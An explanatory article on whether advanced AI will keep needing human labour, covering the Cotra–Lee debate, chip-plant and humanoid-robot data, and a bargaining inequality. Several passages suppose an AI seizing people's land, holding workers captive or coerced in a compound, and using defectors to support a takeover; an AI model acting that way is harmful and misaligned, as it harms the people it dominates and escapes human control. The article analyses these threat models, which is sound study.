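# Whether humans can stay useful to AI once AI no longer depends on them

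## What it means for AI to need people, and for people to be useful

Artificial intelligence depends on human work. People mine the minerals for its chips, make the chips, build the data centres and keep the electricity flowing. When an AI system's output calls for physical action, a person usually has to take it. Engineers are trying to hand all of these jobs to machines. Writers in economics, philosophy and AI safety disagree about whether AI would still have any use for people if the engineers succeeded, and whether being useful would protect people. Their question concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals over long periods and have the power to act on them. If a system only carries out its owner's instructions, the owner's needs matter instead.

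Imagine such an AI in a data centre powered by a single plant. Forty technicians maintain the plant, and if they all stopped working, the AI would soon lose power. Ten years later, robots can do everything the technicians do. The AI can now let the technicians go, keep them because they cost less than robots, or decide that it would rather have the land their houses stand on. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, was describing this kind of change when he said, as MIT Sloan reported, that AI might hold on to people at first, "to keep the power stations running", and perhaps no longer than that.

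Before the robots came, the AI depended on the technicians. Dependence means that AI would lose something it cannot replace if people stopped working or died. Usefulness is a weaker condition. People are useful to AI when dealing with them gets it something more cheaply than it could get it alone. The robots end the dependence as soon as they work, but they end the usefulness only if they are also cheap. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that has stopped depending on people across the whole industrial economy rather than in one plant. The term means AI systems and machinery that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

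### Three claims that do not follow from one another

Popular arguments tend to treat three different claims as one: that AI cannot do without people, that AI gains by dealing with them, and that AI has reason to leave them alive and free. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the power would go off without people, so only a suicidal AI would wipe them out. It concludes that a rational AI will cooperate with people and live beside them in peace. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* suggests that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, since they already work devotedly for AI and are "pretty cheap too".

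Each of these steps can fail in the power plant example. If the plant also supplies the town where the technicians live, they would keep it running for their own homes and hospital, whatever the AI did. The AI would need them but gain nothing by offering them a contract, because it would get the electricity anyway.

Suppose robots can now do the technicians' work, but the technicians charge slightly less, so the AI saves money by keeping them on. But the town stands on the only flat ground for miles, and a second data centre there would be worth far more to the AI each year than the saving on wages. If nothing stops it, the AI does better by clearing the town. The AI's gain from dealing with people therefore gives it a reason to continue only while no alternative is worth more to it.

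Being needed does not guarantee people freedom either. An AI that depends on its technicians has reason to keep them alive and working, but it could do that by holding them captive. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives one of the more careful versions of the argument from need. It argues that an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would also destroy itself, because people run the power grid and make the chips. The post concedes that the AI might enslave or persuade people with the right skills until it acquired those skills itself, but predicts that this would be difficult because so many specialists in so many countries would have to go along. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* made the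 same point by noting that people depend on farm animals and still keep them as livestock.

AI could need some people without needing everyone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argued over how many humans an AI civilisation would require. Lee, a journalist who expects AI to need people for decades, thought thousands far too few. He did not commit to a figure, but mentioned anything from millions to hundreds of millions. Even hundreds of millions would leave out most of the eight billion people now alive.

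Dependence can also give the dependent side a reason to end it. Another reader of the LessWrong post *The AI apocalypse myth* observed that Uber set about developing driverless cars even though it needed human drivers to make any money. In response to such comments, its author granted that AI would one day no longer need people, but argued that empathy and compassion might grow along with intelligence. That may be true, and an AI that cared about people would have reason to leave them alive and free even if it neither needed them nor gained anything from them. But this is a claim about what AI will value, and AI's reliance on people for electricity doesn't support it.

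### From Butler to the survey of 2015

The argument from need is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*, published a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He signed it "Cellarius", and it is collected with his other early journalism in *Canterbury Pieces*. Half in jest, Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were breeding their own successors. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

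At this point in the letter, Butler reasons almost cheerfully that machines will treat us kindly, as people on the whole treat their animals, because machines depend on us as we depend on animals. They need people to feed and repair them, to break up their remains for new machines, and above all to help them reproduce. Until machines grow reproductive organs, he writes, they are "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species".

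Within a paragraph, Butler infers that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us, but his own examples weaken the argument. He lists sheep and cattle among the animals that people treat well. He replies that machines cannot eat us, but the people he describes are still domesticated, even if they are better fed than before. He also saw that the dependence might end, and that people would be the ones to end it. Machines were already helping to make machines, and he thought the reproductive organs they lacked might well develop because "man's interest lies in that direction", though he put the day a long way off. Butler then reverses course and demands the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

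Two years later, in the same newspaper, he rejected the premise. He now wrote that machines were extra limbs of the human body and that it was a mistake to treat them as a rival race. On that view, the question of what machines owe to people does not arise, because machines are part of people.

A century and a half after Butler, better statements of the argument that AI will need people were still hard to find. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was preparing a survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of advanced AI, publicly asked for "AIs will need humans" arguments. His category for claims that AI poses no great danger because it will always want something only people have contained just two entries, one of them Butler's. He already had enough sources for the economic argument that AI would do better by trading with people than by destroying them, so he asked for arguments that destroying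 people would deprive AI of something essentially irreplaceable. The first kind of argument claims that people are useful to AI, and the second claims that AI depends on them. One person who replied added that AI needing people would not guarantee a good outcome.

The finished survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), has no heading for the argument from need under "Do nothing". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.) The trade argument appears under "Integrate with society", in a subsection on legal and economic controls. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss trade as something that might work within a system of enforced laws, whereas popular versions of the argument present it as a fact about AI that makes precautions unnecessary. They also warn that technology can push wages below what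 a worker needs to survive, and that an AI that gained from trading with people might still prefer to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner. They conclude that such schemes need strong enforcement, which would itself require AI systems that respect human values, and nobody yet knew how to build those.

### Counting the room for a bargain

Both of those doubts are about amounts, so it helps to write the amounts down. The inequality that follows is this reference's own bookkeeping and comes from no published source. A peaceful bargain between an AI and a group of people has room only if

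a ≥ k + t + max(0, Q − F)

All five letters stand for yearly sums.

- a, the replacement cost, is what the AI would have to spend to get the service without people. At the power plant it is the cost of running robots.
- k, the upkeep, is the least that people must receive from the AI to live and do the work.
- t, the dealing costs, covers instructing people, checking what they did, waiting for them and correcting their mistakes. The Live Science article imagines a future AI concluding that people "really aren't worth the bother", and t is the price of the bother.
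- Q is what the AI would gain by seizing what people hold.
- F is what the seizure would cost it, spread over the years.

The inequality comes from comparing the AI's three options. If it hires people, it saves a but pays their wages and the dealing costs. If it leaves them alone and does the work itself, it gains nothing. If it robs them, it gains Q − F, which may be negative. The AI will prefer to hire only if hiring beats both alternatives, and people can accept only a wage of at least k. The term max(0, Q − F) is the value of the better alternative, which is zero if robbery would lose money and Q − F if it would make money.

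The part about seizure resembles an earlier argument about war. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things they could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates this with a strong state that has an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better to divide what they are disputing roughly four to one, in proportion to their strength, and avoid the destruction. On Fearon's account, wars still happen when the sides misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or when they face a commitment problem, in which one side will later be strong enough to break the deal and cannot bind itself now. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to AI and humanity and argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between them. The inequality doesn't account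 for these failures, so it gives a condition that a peaceful bargain must meet but doesn't show that the parties will reach one or keep it.

Suppose that robots would cost the AI 100 a year, in any unit of money. The technicians need 20 to live on, and managing them costs 10. Their land and goods would bring the AI 50 a year, but taking them would cost 40, so robbery would net 10. The right-hand side is then 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, which leaves a margin of 60 below the cost of robots.

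Then robots get cheaper, until a is 30. The right-hand side is still 40, so the bargain falls short by 10. The bargain fails even earlier, while the technicians are still useful. When robots cost 35, the technicians save the AI 5 a year after it pays for their upkeep and supervision, but robbery nets more, at 10.

If a stays at 30 but F rises to 60, because the town has found allies or the AI must answer to a court, robbery would lose the AI 10 a year. The last term then drops to zero, and the inequality just holds, with 30 on the left and 20 + 10 on the right. Only F has changed, and the technicians are no better at their jobs than before. Legal proposals can affect both sides of the comparison at once. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article by Salib and Goldstein in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, so that people and AI could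 make many small exchanges over time that are worth more to each than a fight. It also lists ways in which catastrophic conflict could still break out.

When AI depends on people, a has no upper limit, because AI couldn't get the service from anyone else at any price. There is then always room for a bargain, however much it costs to keep people and however much AI would gain by taking their property. Butler and the AI Impacts post are right about this much. Once AI no longer depends on people, a becomes finite, and whether there is still room for a bargain depends on how large it is. It could stay large for a long time.

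The other consequence concerns people who live on their own resources. They ask nothing of the AI, so if they also do nothing for it, it has no upkeep to provide and no bargain to strike. It can leave them in peace even if they are entirely useless to it, provided that F is at least as large as Q. Sotala and Yampolskiy use retirement to illustrate a similar idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who relies on laws that both sides have an interest in keeping. The young could in principle band together and take the wealth of the old, who no longer contribute to production, but they do not. Humanity might retire on its savings in the same way. Pensioners, however, can vote and go to court, and many of the young expect to be old one day. All of this adds to F, and people facing a much stronger AI could not take such protections for granted.

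The inequality assumes that people contribute only their work. If they could also give up some of their property and still live, its value would be added to a on the left. The inequality also doesn't determine who gets the gains. In the case with room of 60, the technicians' wage could be anywhere from 20 to 80, and at 20 it would cover only what they need to live. Forced labour is left out too, and it is most tempting where people's work is hardest to replace.

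## What AI still needs people for, and how that need could end

The forty technicians in the imagined power plant are only some of the people an AI would need. Others dig up quartz, refine silicon, slice it into wafers and print circuits on them, using machines that have supply chains of their own. Still others build the data centre, fill it with servers and replace the ones that fail. To do without people altogether, an AI would need robots, or some equivalent, at each of these steps.

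Losing some workers would affect the AI much sooner than losing others. If everyone who runs the power grid stopped work, the data centres would soon lose power. If the miners who supply quartz for chipmaking stopped, existing chips would keep running until they wore out. With a large enough stock of spares, the AI might run for years without those miners.

### From quartz to electricity

The purest natural quartz comes from two mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, according to *From Sand to Superintelligence*, a self-published account of the chip supply chain. Manufacturers make it into crucibles, the pots in which they melt silicon for wafers. In 2024 a wildfire and Hurricane Helene both threatened the town, giving chipmakers around the world reason to worry about their supply. Two mines don't need many workers, but an AI that lost those workers would have to run the mines itself or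 find another material.

Lithography, the step that prints the circuits, is even more concentrated. The essay *The Silicon Leash* argues that even a superintelligence could not design its way around the monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, the chip plants that cost $20–40 billion each, and the know-how that nobody has written down. It also argues that AI will put office workers out of a job first, that they will stop spending, and that the chip industry, which depends on their spending, will collapse and the AI will fail with it. That could happen while chipmakers still have to sell their chips to stay open. An AI that controlled the plants and their suppliers could run them for its own use, and would then still need the workers but not the customers.

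Cotra and Lee argue mostly from examples when they discuss mines, power lines and data centres. Lee mentions logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cable and crawling under floors to connect it. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and record which steps people do and which robots do, starting with power production and with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Factory statistics give a rough idea of what such a map would show. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, or one robot to about 66 people. South Korea, the most automated country, has one to about nine. These ratios don't measure the share of work that machines do, because a robot arm can do the work of several people, but they show that factories still employ many people.

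### A night shift without the workers

Chip plants are among the most automated factories, but a labour dispute in April 2026 showed how much they still rely on people. Some 40,000 members of Samsung's unions, by the unions' count, attended a pay rally at the company's complex in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, and many of them skipped the night shift that followed. Output during that shift fell by 58% on the foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, and by 18% on the memory lines, according to union figures reported in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). *Samsung Braces For Unprecedented Chaos After Union Rally*, from the trade site Wccftech, describes the memory plants as highly mechanised and the foundry lines as more labour-intensive, which would explain the gap.

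The union had an interest in reporting a large number. An unknown share of the staff stayed at work, so the memory lines were not unstaffed when they ran at 82%. One night is also a short test, because machines that need servicing the following week can still run that night. The unions were planning an 18-day strike for May, with nearly 45,000 people expected to join, and Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung thought a complete shutdown was possible. The company had already begun feeding fewer wafers into its lines, because a line that stops partway through processing ruins wafers worth $20,000 each.

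Much of the remaining work is maintenance. Technicians regularly open the machines to clean, inspect and calibrate them, and to replace parts before they fail. Chip plants still do this largely by hand, according to *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, which Shim wrote in April 2026 for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. More than 97% of the arrangements for packing and moving components don't accommodate robots. Each manufacturer also builds and documents its machines differently, so a robot that can service one machine may not be able to service another.

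In the summer of 2025, SEMI and its partners also asked 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix how long this would last, as the Asia Business Daily reported in *Semiconductor Industry*. About half thought automating maintenance would take ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, which points to late 2033. Two of those companies have promised faster automation. SK hynix plans an "autonomous fab" (chip plant) by 2030, according to the Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. Samsung is aiming for plants with no staff by the same year. Saleem, in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*, reads the plan as a response to the pay dispute, which would mean that the workers' power to stop the lines gave Samsung another reason to replace them.

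The survey is probably the better guide, because a company announcing a target has an incentive to impress investors. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, the abstract of an industry keynote, also describes automated maintenance as still confined to isolated pilot projects. But SEMI writes standards, so it has an interest in its conclusion that a lack of standards was the main thing holding automation back.

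### Cotra's forecast and Lee's

Industrial plants can keep using people after machines become able to do the job, so Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI includes the machinery as well as the AI systems. Imagine that AI could run every power station in the world by operating robots, but people still ran them. If everyone then died, Cotra writes, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy enough robots to save the grid, though they might find some ingenious way out. AI that was capable of running the grid would therefore still depend on people until enough robots were in place.

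Cotra thinks this makes the milestone better for forecasting. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as machines can handle every step. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks could delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

Shim reports that the industry takes more than eight years on average to go from recognising a need for standards to using them, and attributes the gap to causes other than technology. SEMI's findings are weaker evidence against Cotra than they look, because the robots SEMI has in mind need redesigned machines, labels and packaging. A robot that could do whatever a technician's hands and eyes can do would work on the machines as they are. Cotra's couple of years would begin only once such robots existed, so the survey is better evidence of how far off they are than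 of what would happen afterwards.

Her definition also requires the AI systems to be able to go on copying themselves indefinitely. They could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out and they would have to mine, build and generate more power. Over the long run they would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories and with dangers such as geomagnetic storms. If people died out, an AI with ten years' worth of spare chips and robots that could run the grid would not yet meet this definition, but it would have ten years to build what it lacked. For anyone worried about what an AI might do to people, the point at which it could survive that long could matter more than the point at which it meets the definition.

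Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never comes. The chip industry's average answer for when maintenance will be automated falls between Cotra's five- and ten-year marks. Maintenance is only one kind of work in one link of the chain, and self-sufficiency requires automating every kind of work in every link, so that answer fits better with self-sufficient AI arriving after 2033 than before.

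### Hands and brains

Lee's first reason is that robots lack good hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it, which is harder for a machine than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot on it. She also gave the usual reply that a self-driving car makes up for weaker cameras with radar and laser ranging, and a robot hand might make up for a weaker sense of touch in a similar way.

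Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. Denain and Rivière (2026) offer some support in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers, which suggests that good software can make up for crude hands. Robot software may also improve faster than it used to. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system from NVIDIA called ENPIRE. The system, which Clark calls crude, has physical robots run through cycles of experiment and execution by themselves, as AI agents already do on computers.

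Tesla, however, is giving its humanoid robot roughly 50 actuators per hand, according to Denain and Rivière, an expense that would be hard to justify if simple grippers were enough. Cotra isn't sure, and wants to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is price, which falls as production grows. If not, nobody knows how to build one, and more production won't help. Lee concedes that poor hands might be enough if the robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

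### Counting humanoids

Both named humanoid robots as something to watch. Humanoids matter because they could, in principle, take over jobs in places built for people. Lee said that a rapid rise in their number, even if the robots were unimpressive, would be a sign that he was wrong.

Production of humanoid robots is rising. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and the market research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000 shipped that year, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. For the first half of 2026 alone, IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other analysts' estimates of 19,100 and just over 22,000 for the same half-year, along with a Chinese industry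 alliance's claim of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The alliance's figure is the highest, and the alliance has the most reason to inflate it, but by any of these counts output has at least tripled in a year.

Far fewer of these robots do a job. The International Federation of Robotics found that only about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of those went to research institutes or to companies collecting data for AI models. Reuters reported in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. The firm Interact Analysis estimated that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 were in real-world use, mostly in small trials, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026).

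Analysts disagree about how the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 are being used. Counterpoint Research (2026) assigned more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently, since a dancing robot that a company rents out could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Counterpoint's finer categories are more informative here, and by its count fewer than one in five humanoids went to a factory or warehouse.

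Lee's sign has therefore partly appeared. Denain and Rivière warn against reading much into it, because the figures start from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The International Federation of Robotics, in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), expects no mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term.

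### Batteries, repair and the size of the fleet

Lee's second reason is that robots wear out. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades if it gets food. He now looks too pessimistic about price. IDC's figures for 2025, about $440 million for nearly 18,000 robots, give an average of roughly $24,000 each. But most of those robots perform on stage or sit in laboratories, and one able to replace an electrician may cost much more.

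How long a robot works before it breaks could matter more than its price, but shipment figures don't show it. Once production has been steady for a while, the number of working robots is roughly the yearly output multiplied by the average working life. If factories make ten million robots a year, the fleet will be 50 million if each robot lasts five years, but only five million if each lasts six months, and somebody has to collect and scrap the broken ones. Repairs make robots last longer but also take work, and if people do that work, the AI still depends on them.

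Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly production of humanoid robots could grow. The tightest bottleneck they found is the reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Their typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, so current capacity would support about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no one else bought any. In a scenario where robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and money is not a constraint, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Their estimate assumes that people, not AI systems, run the expansion, and it leaves out robots building robots, which would speed up the expansion later.

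Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a first good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. At a constant 10 million a year, reaching 100 million would take another ten years after 2030, which is within his range. If output kept doubling every year, it would take about three years, and the whole build-up would take six. So his range is cautious but not unreasonable for a world in which people do the building. He and Cotra differ more over when the good prototype will arrive, which can't be determined from production figures.

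### What the workers know

Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the work depends on things individual workers know but have never written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. AI systems would face the same problem if people died before passing this knowledge on.

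Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable. She adds that a fast-learning AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

For now, the evidence favours Lee. The Korean industry groups found that chipmakers still rely heavily on operators' experience in maintenance and record much of the work by hand, in formats that vary between manufacturers. Experience that no one has recorded can't be used to train a model. But SK hynix says it is now turning its engineers' judgement into data for the AI that will help run its plants, which is the method Cotra predicted. By its own account, the company has cut the time for tasks such as maintenance and defect analysis by more than half. Lee's thought experiment also has everyone vanish at once, whereas an AI could wait until it had learned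 what it needed.

### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of most jobs with specialised machines and keep a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot, unloading the self-driving truck or repairing whatever has jammed. He recalls that around 2016 Waymo's driverless-car software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, told ChinaTalk in *Why Robots are Coming* that he also thinks robots are far more likely to work alongside people than to replace them completely.

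Geography makes it hard to do without the people who do the last 1% of the work. If 30 million people now keep the chain going and machines take over 99% of everyone's work, 300,000 people could do the rest, as long as the AI could move tasks freely between places. But Lee points out that if a mine in Chile jams, somebody has to be in Chile. If the chain has 100,000 sites and each needs one person on call day and night, each site will need four or five people working ordinary hours, or 400,000 to 500,000 in all. Most of them will be idle most of the time. Further automation at a site won't reduce that number until the site can run without anybody.

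Cotra answers that robots will become general-purpose, as language models did. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with a method made for each. Later, one kind of model learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers had trained it on a very broad range of material. If robots develop the same way, they could quickly take over the odd jobs that make up Lee's last 1%, all at around the same time. Lee thinks it is more economical to have a person feed a machine bolted to the floor than to use a general-purpose robot. He may well be right while people are available and cheap to hire, but companies would then be using people by choice. An AI could stop needing people well before companies stopped hiring them, though it would still have to build the robots that companies hadn't bought.

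### Routes around robots

Most of Lee's reasons would no longer apply if AI didn't need conventional robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems in a data centre could plausibly direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would need no gearboxes or technicians. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it no longer needed anything from us. It could reach that point by using existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA-synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology.

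Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to do without people, but he doubts it would be quick. Engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Cells repair themselves, and conventional manufacturing has nothing like them.

This route accounts for much of the difference between the two forecasts, and neither shipment figures nor surveys of chip engineers bear on it. Cotra says she finds it hard to assign it a very low probability. Its speed would depend on how much a superintelligent system could work out by reasoning alone and how much it would have to learn from experiments, which take time however intelligent the system is. Someone who thinks few experiments would be needed could accept everything Lee says about robots and still expect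 AI to stop needing people within ten years.

### From tens of millions to thousands

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, though the answer depends on which supporting work is counted. Collier asked how anyone could separate the chips and the electricity from the rest of the economy. A chip plant needs solvents and spare parts, and its workers need food, hospitals and schools for their children. Cotra would like to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and to track how that number changes over the years.

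The number of people AI needs may rise before it falls, because replacing them would first require more workers to build and run factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and new plants need staff. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and then between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run the factories.

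What an AI could do depends heavily on whether it needs thousands of people or millions. If it needs ten million people spread over dozens of countries, it has to keep most of their societies running, because they won't work for long without food, medicine and safe homes. To hold them by force, it would have to run something like a state, and it couldn't do that in secret.

If AI needed only a few thousand people, they could live in one fenced compound and eat from a warehouse. The AI could threaten them, pay them or look for volunteers, and Cotra notes that at this scale a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough to support a takeover. Each of them might be very hard to replace and would therefore have some bargaining power, but people outside the compound would not share that power because AI would no longer depend on them.

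The skills AI needs from people matter as well as the number of people it needs. If the remaining work requires experienced chip engineers, the AI has to find and keep particular people, but almost anyone could do manual work that an AI directs through a camera and an earpiece. Lee expects AI to need only this kind of manual work a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively.

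### The researchers

AI also relies on people to design the next model. If every AI researcher stopped work tomorrow, existing models would keep running but would improve more slowly or not at all. Losing the researchers would therefore do much less immediate harm to an AI than losing the people who run the grid.

This is also the link that the companies can automate most easily, since the work happens on their own computers and doesn't require waiting for robots. Cotra observes that they are already automating as much of it as they can. In September 2026, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out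 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An outside test had less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues, in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. An AI may be able to do most of the steps in a research project and still need a person to judge whether the result is good.

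Even so, the need for researchers seems to be shrinking faster than the need for technicians. No robot count or chip-plant survey shows anything like a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If that continues, AI could come to need people much more for physical work than for research. It could then direct its own research toward robotics and the other ways of replacing that physical work, which is one reason Cotra's forecast is so much shorter than Lee's. Along the way, she expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody can tell how replaceable the remaining human workers are.

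## People as the senses and hands of AI

An AI that could do most research but had no good robots would still need people to carry, open and inspect things, and it could hire them. In February 2026, software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, can search for people by location, skill and price and pay them to run errands. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, Liteplo argues that AI keeps getting more capable but still lacks a body, while people can move, see, touch and attend events.

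Early listings on the site show the range of work people could do for AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper about agents that hire people, mentions jobs such as attending a meeting, tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. A person visiting that school could check whether the roof leaks, which an AI might not be able to learn from anything online.

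Some of these services would be much easier to replace than others. An AI no longer has to send anyone to see whether a shop is open once the shop has a camera. Collecting a parcel from a third-floor flat takes a robot that can climb stairs and grip objects. Signing a document may require a person for as long as courts and customers insist on one, however good robots become. But an AI that no longer answered to them could ignore that requirement.

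### Licklider's fifteen years

The idea that people and machines could each do what the other can't is older than the modern computer industry. Its best-known form comes from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) compared the coming partnership to that between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other.

In his version, though, people would do the thinking. They would set the goals, ask the questions, propose hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer searched, calculated and plotted. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as finding information or putting other people's measurements into comparable form. He wanted the computer to do that preparatory work.

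Hiring people as hands reverses this arrangement. Licklider described some large computer systems of his day in which the remaining operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis, because they had begun as attempts at full automation and fallen short. A courier working for an AI is in much the same position as those operators.

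Licklider did not expect even the better partnership to last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, although he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, takes him to mean that the partnership might be a temporary stage before full automation, but long enough to be worth thinking about.

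People still set the goals for most computers 66 years later, so the study group's date was far too early. That mistake is a reason to distrust confident dates for the end of human usefulness, but it doesn't support the view that human usefulness will never end. Licklider conceded from the start that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions.

One job he gave to people, handling situations so unlikely that nobody had programmed the machine for them, does carry over to physical work. Each situation is rare, but he pointed out that their combined probability is often far too high to neglect. Lee's last 1% is the same problem in a mine or a factory, where somebody has to be there to free the jammed machine.

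### Cameras and earpieces

A person can clear a jammed machine without understanding it if an AI understands it. In this reference, "directed labour" means physical work that people do by following an AI's step-by-step instructions. Cotra and Lee discuss one example, workers who wear head cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way if enough people were willing, with an AI model making all the high-level decisions. He doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

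*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, describes directed labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion. This is rapid growth in physical production, which takes off once robots can build more robots. Directed labour comes first because it requires better thinking from AI but no better machinery. Workers would carry sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would advise each of them in real time. It would also use what it saw to reorganise whole factories and coordinate people on complicated projects.

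Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, based on three factors. Studies of variation within firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice might double output. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, which gives a factor of three for better planning. The last factor is two, for people who move to manual work after AI takes over their office jobs. The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about 10.

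That is probably too high as an estimate of the gain in each worker's usefulness. The last factor counts additional workers, so the gain per worker is at most sixfold. The other two factors also overlap, since a firm can be productive partly because it employs unusually good workers. It may also have better equipment, which spoken instructions can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar allow for the equipment by using a less exceptional benchmark for firms than for workers (two standard deviations above the average instead of three), but the overlap remains. A twofold or threefold gain per worker seems easier to defend, and would still make it considerably harder for robots to undercut people.

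The gain would also happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. After they reached that limit, an AI that wanted more physical work done would have a reason to build robots. Davidson and Hadshar add that people might lose their freedom, among other things they value, in becoming more productive.

### From the plan to the payment

Directed labour is a loop in which the AI plans a job, tells a worker what to do, receives pictures or readings, checks the result and pays. The homepage of the marketplace RentAHuman, *Hire humans for any task*, simplifies this to a prompt, a match with a worker, proof and payment.

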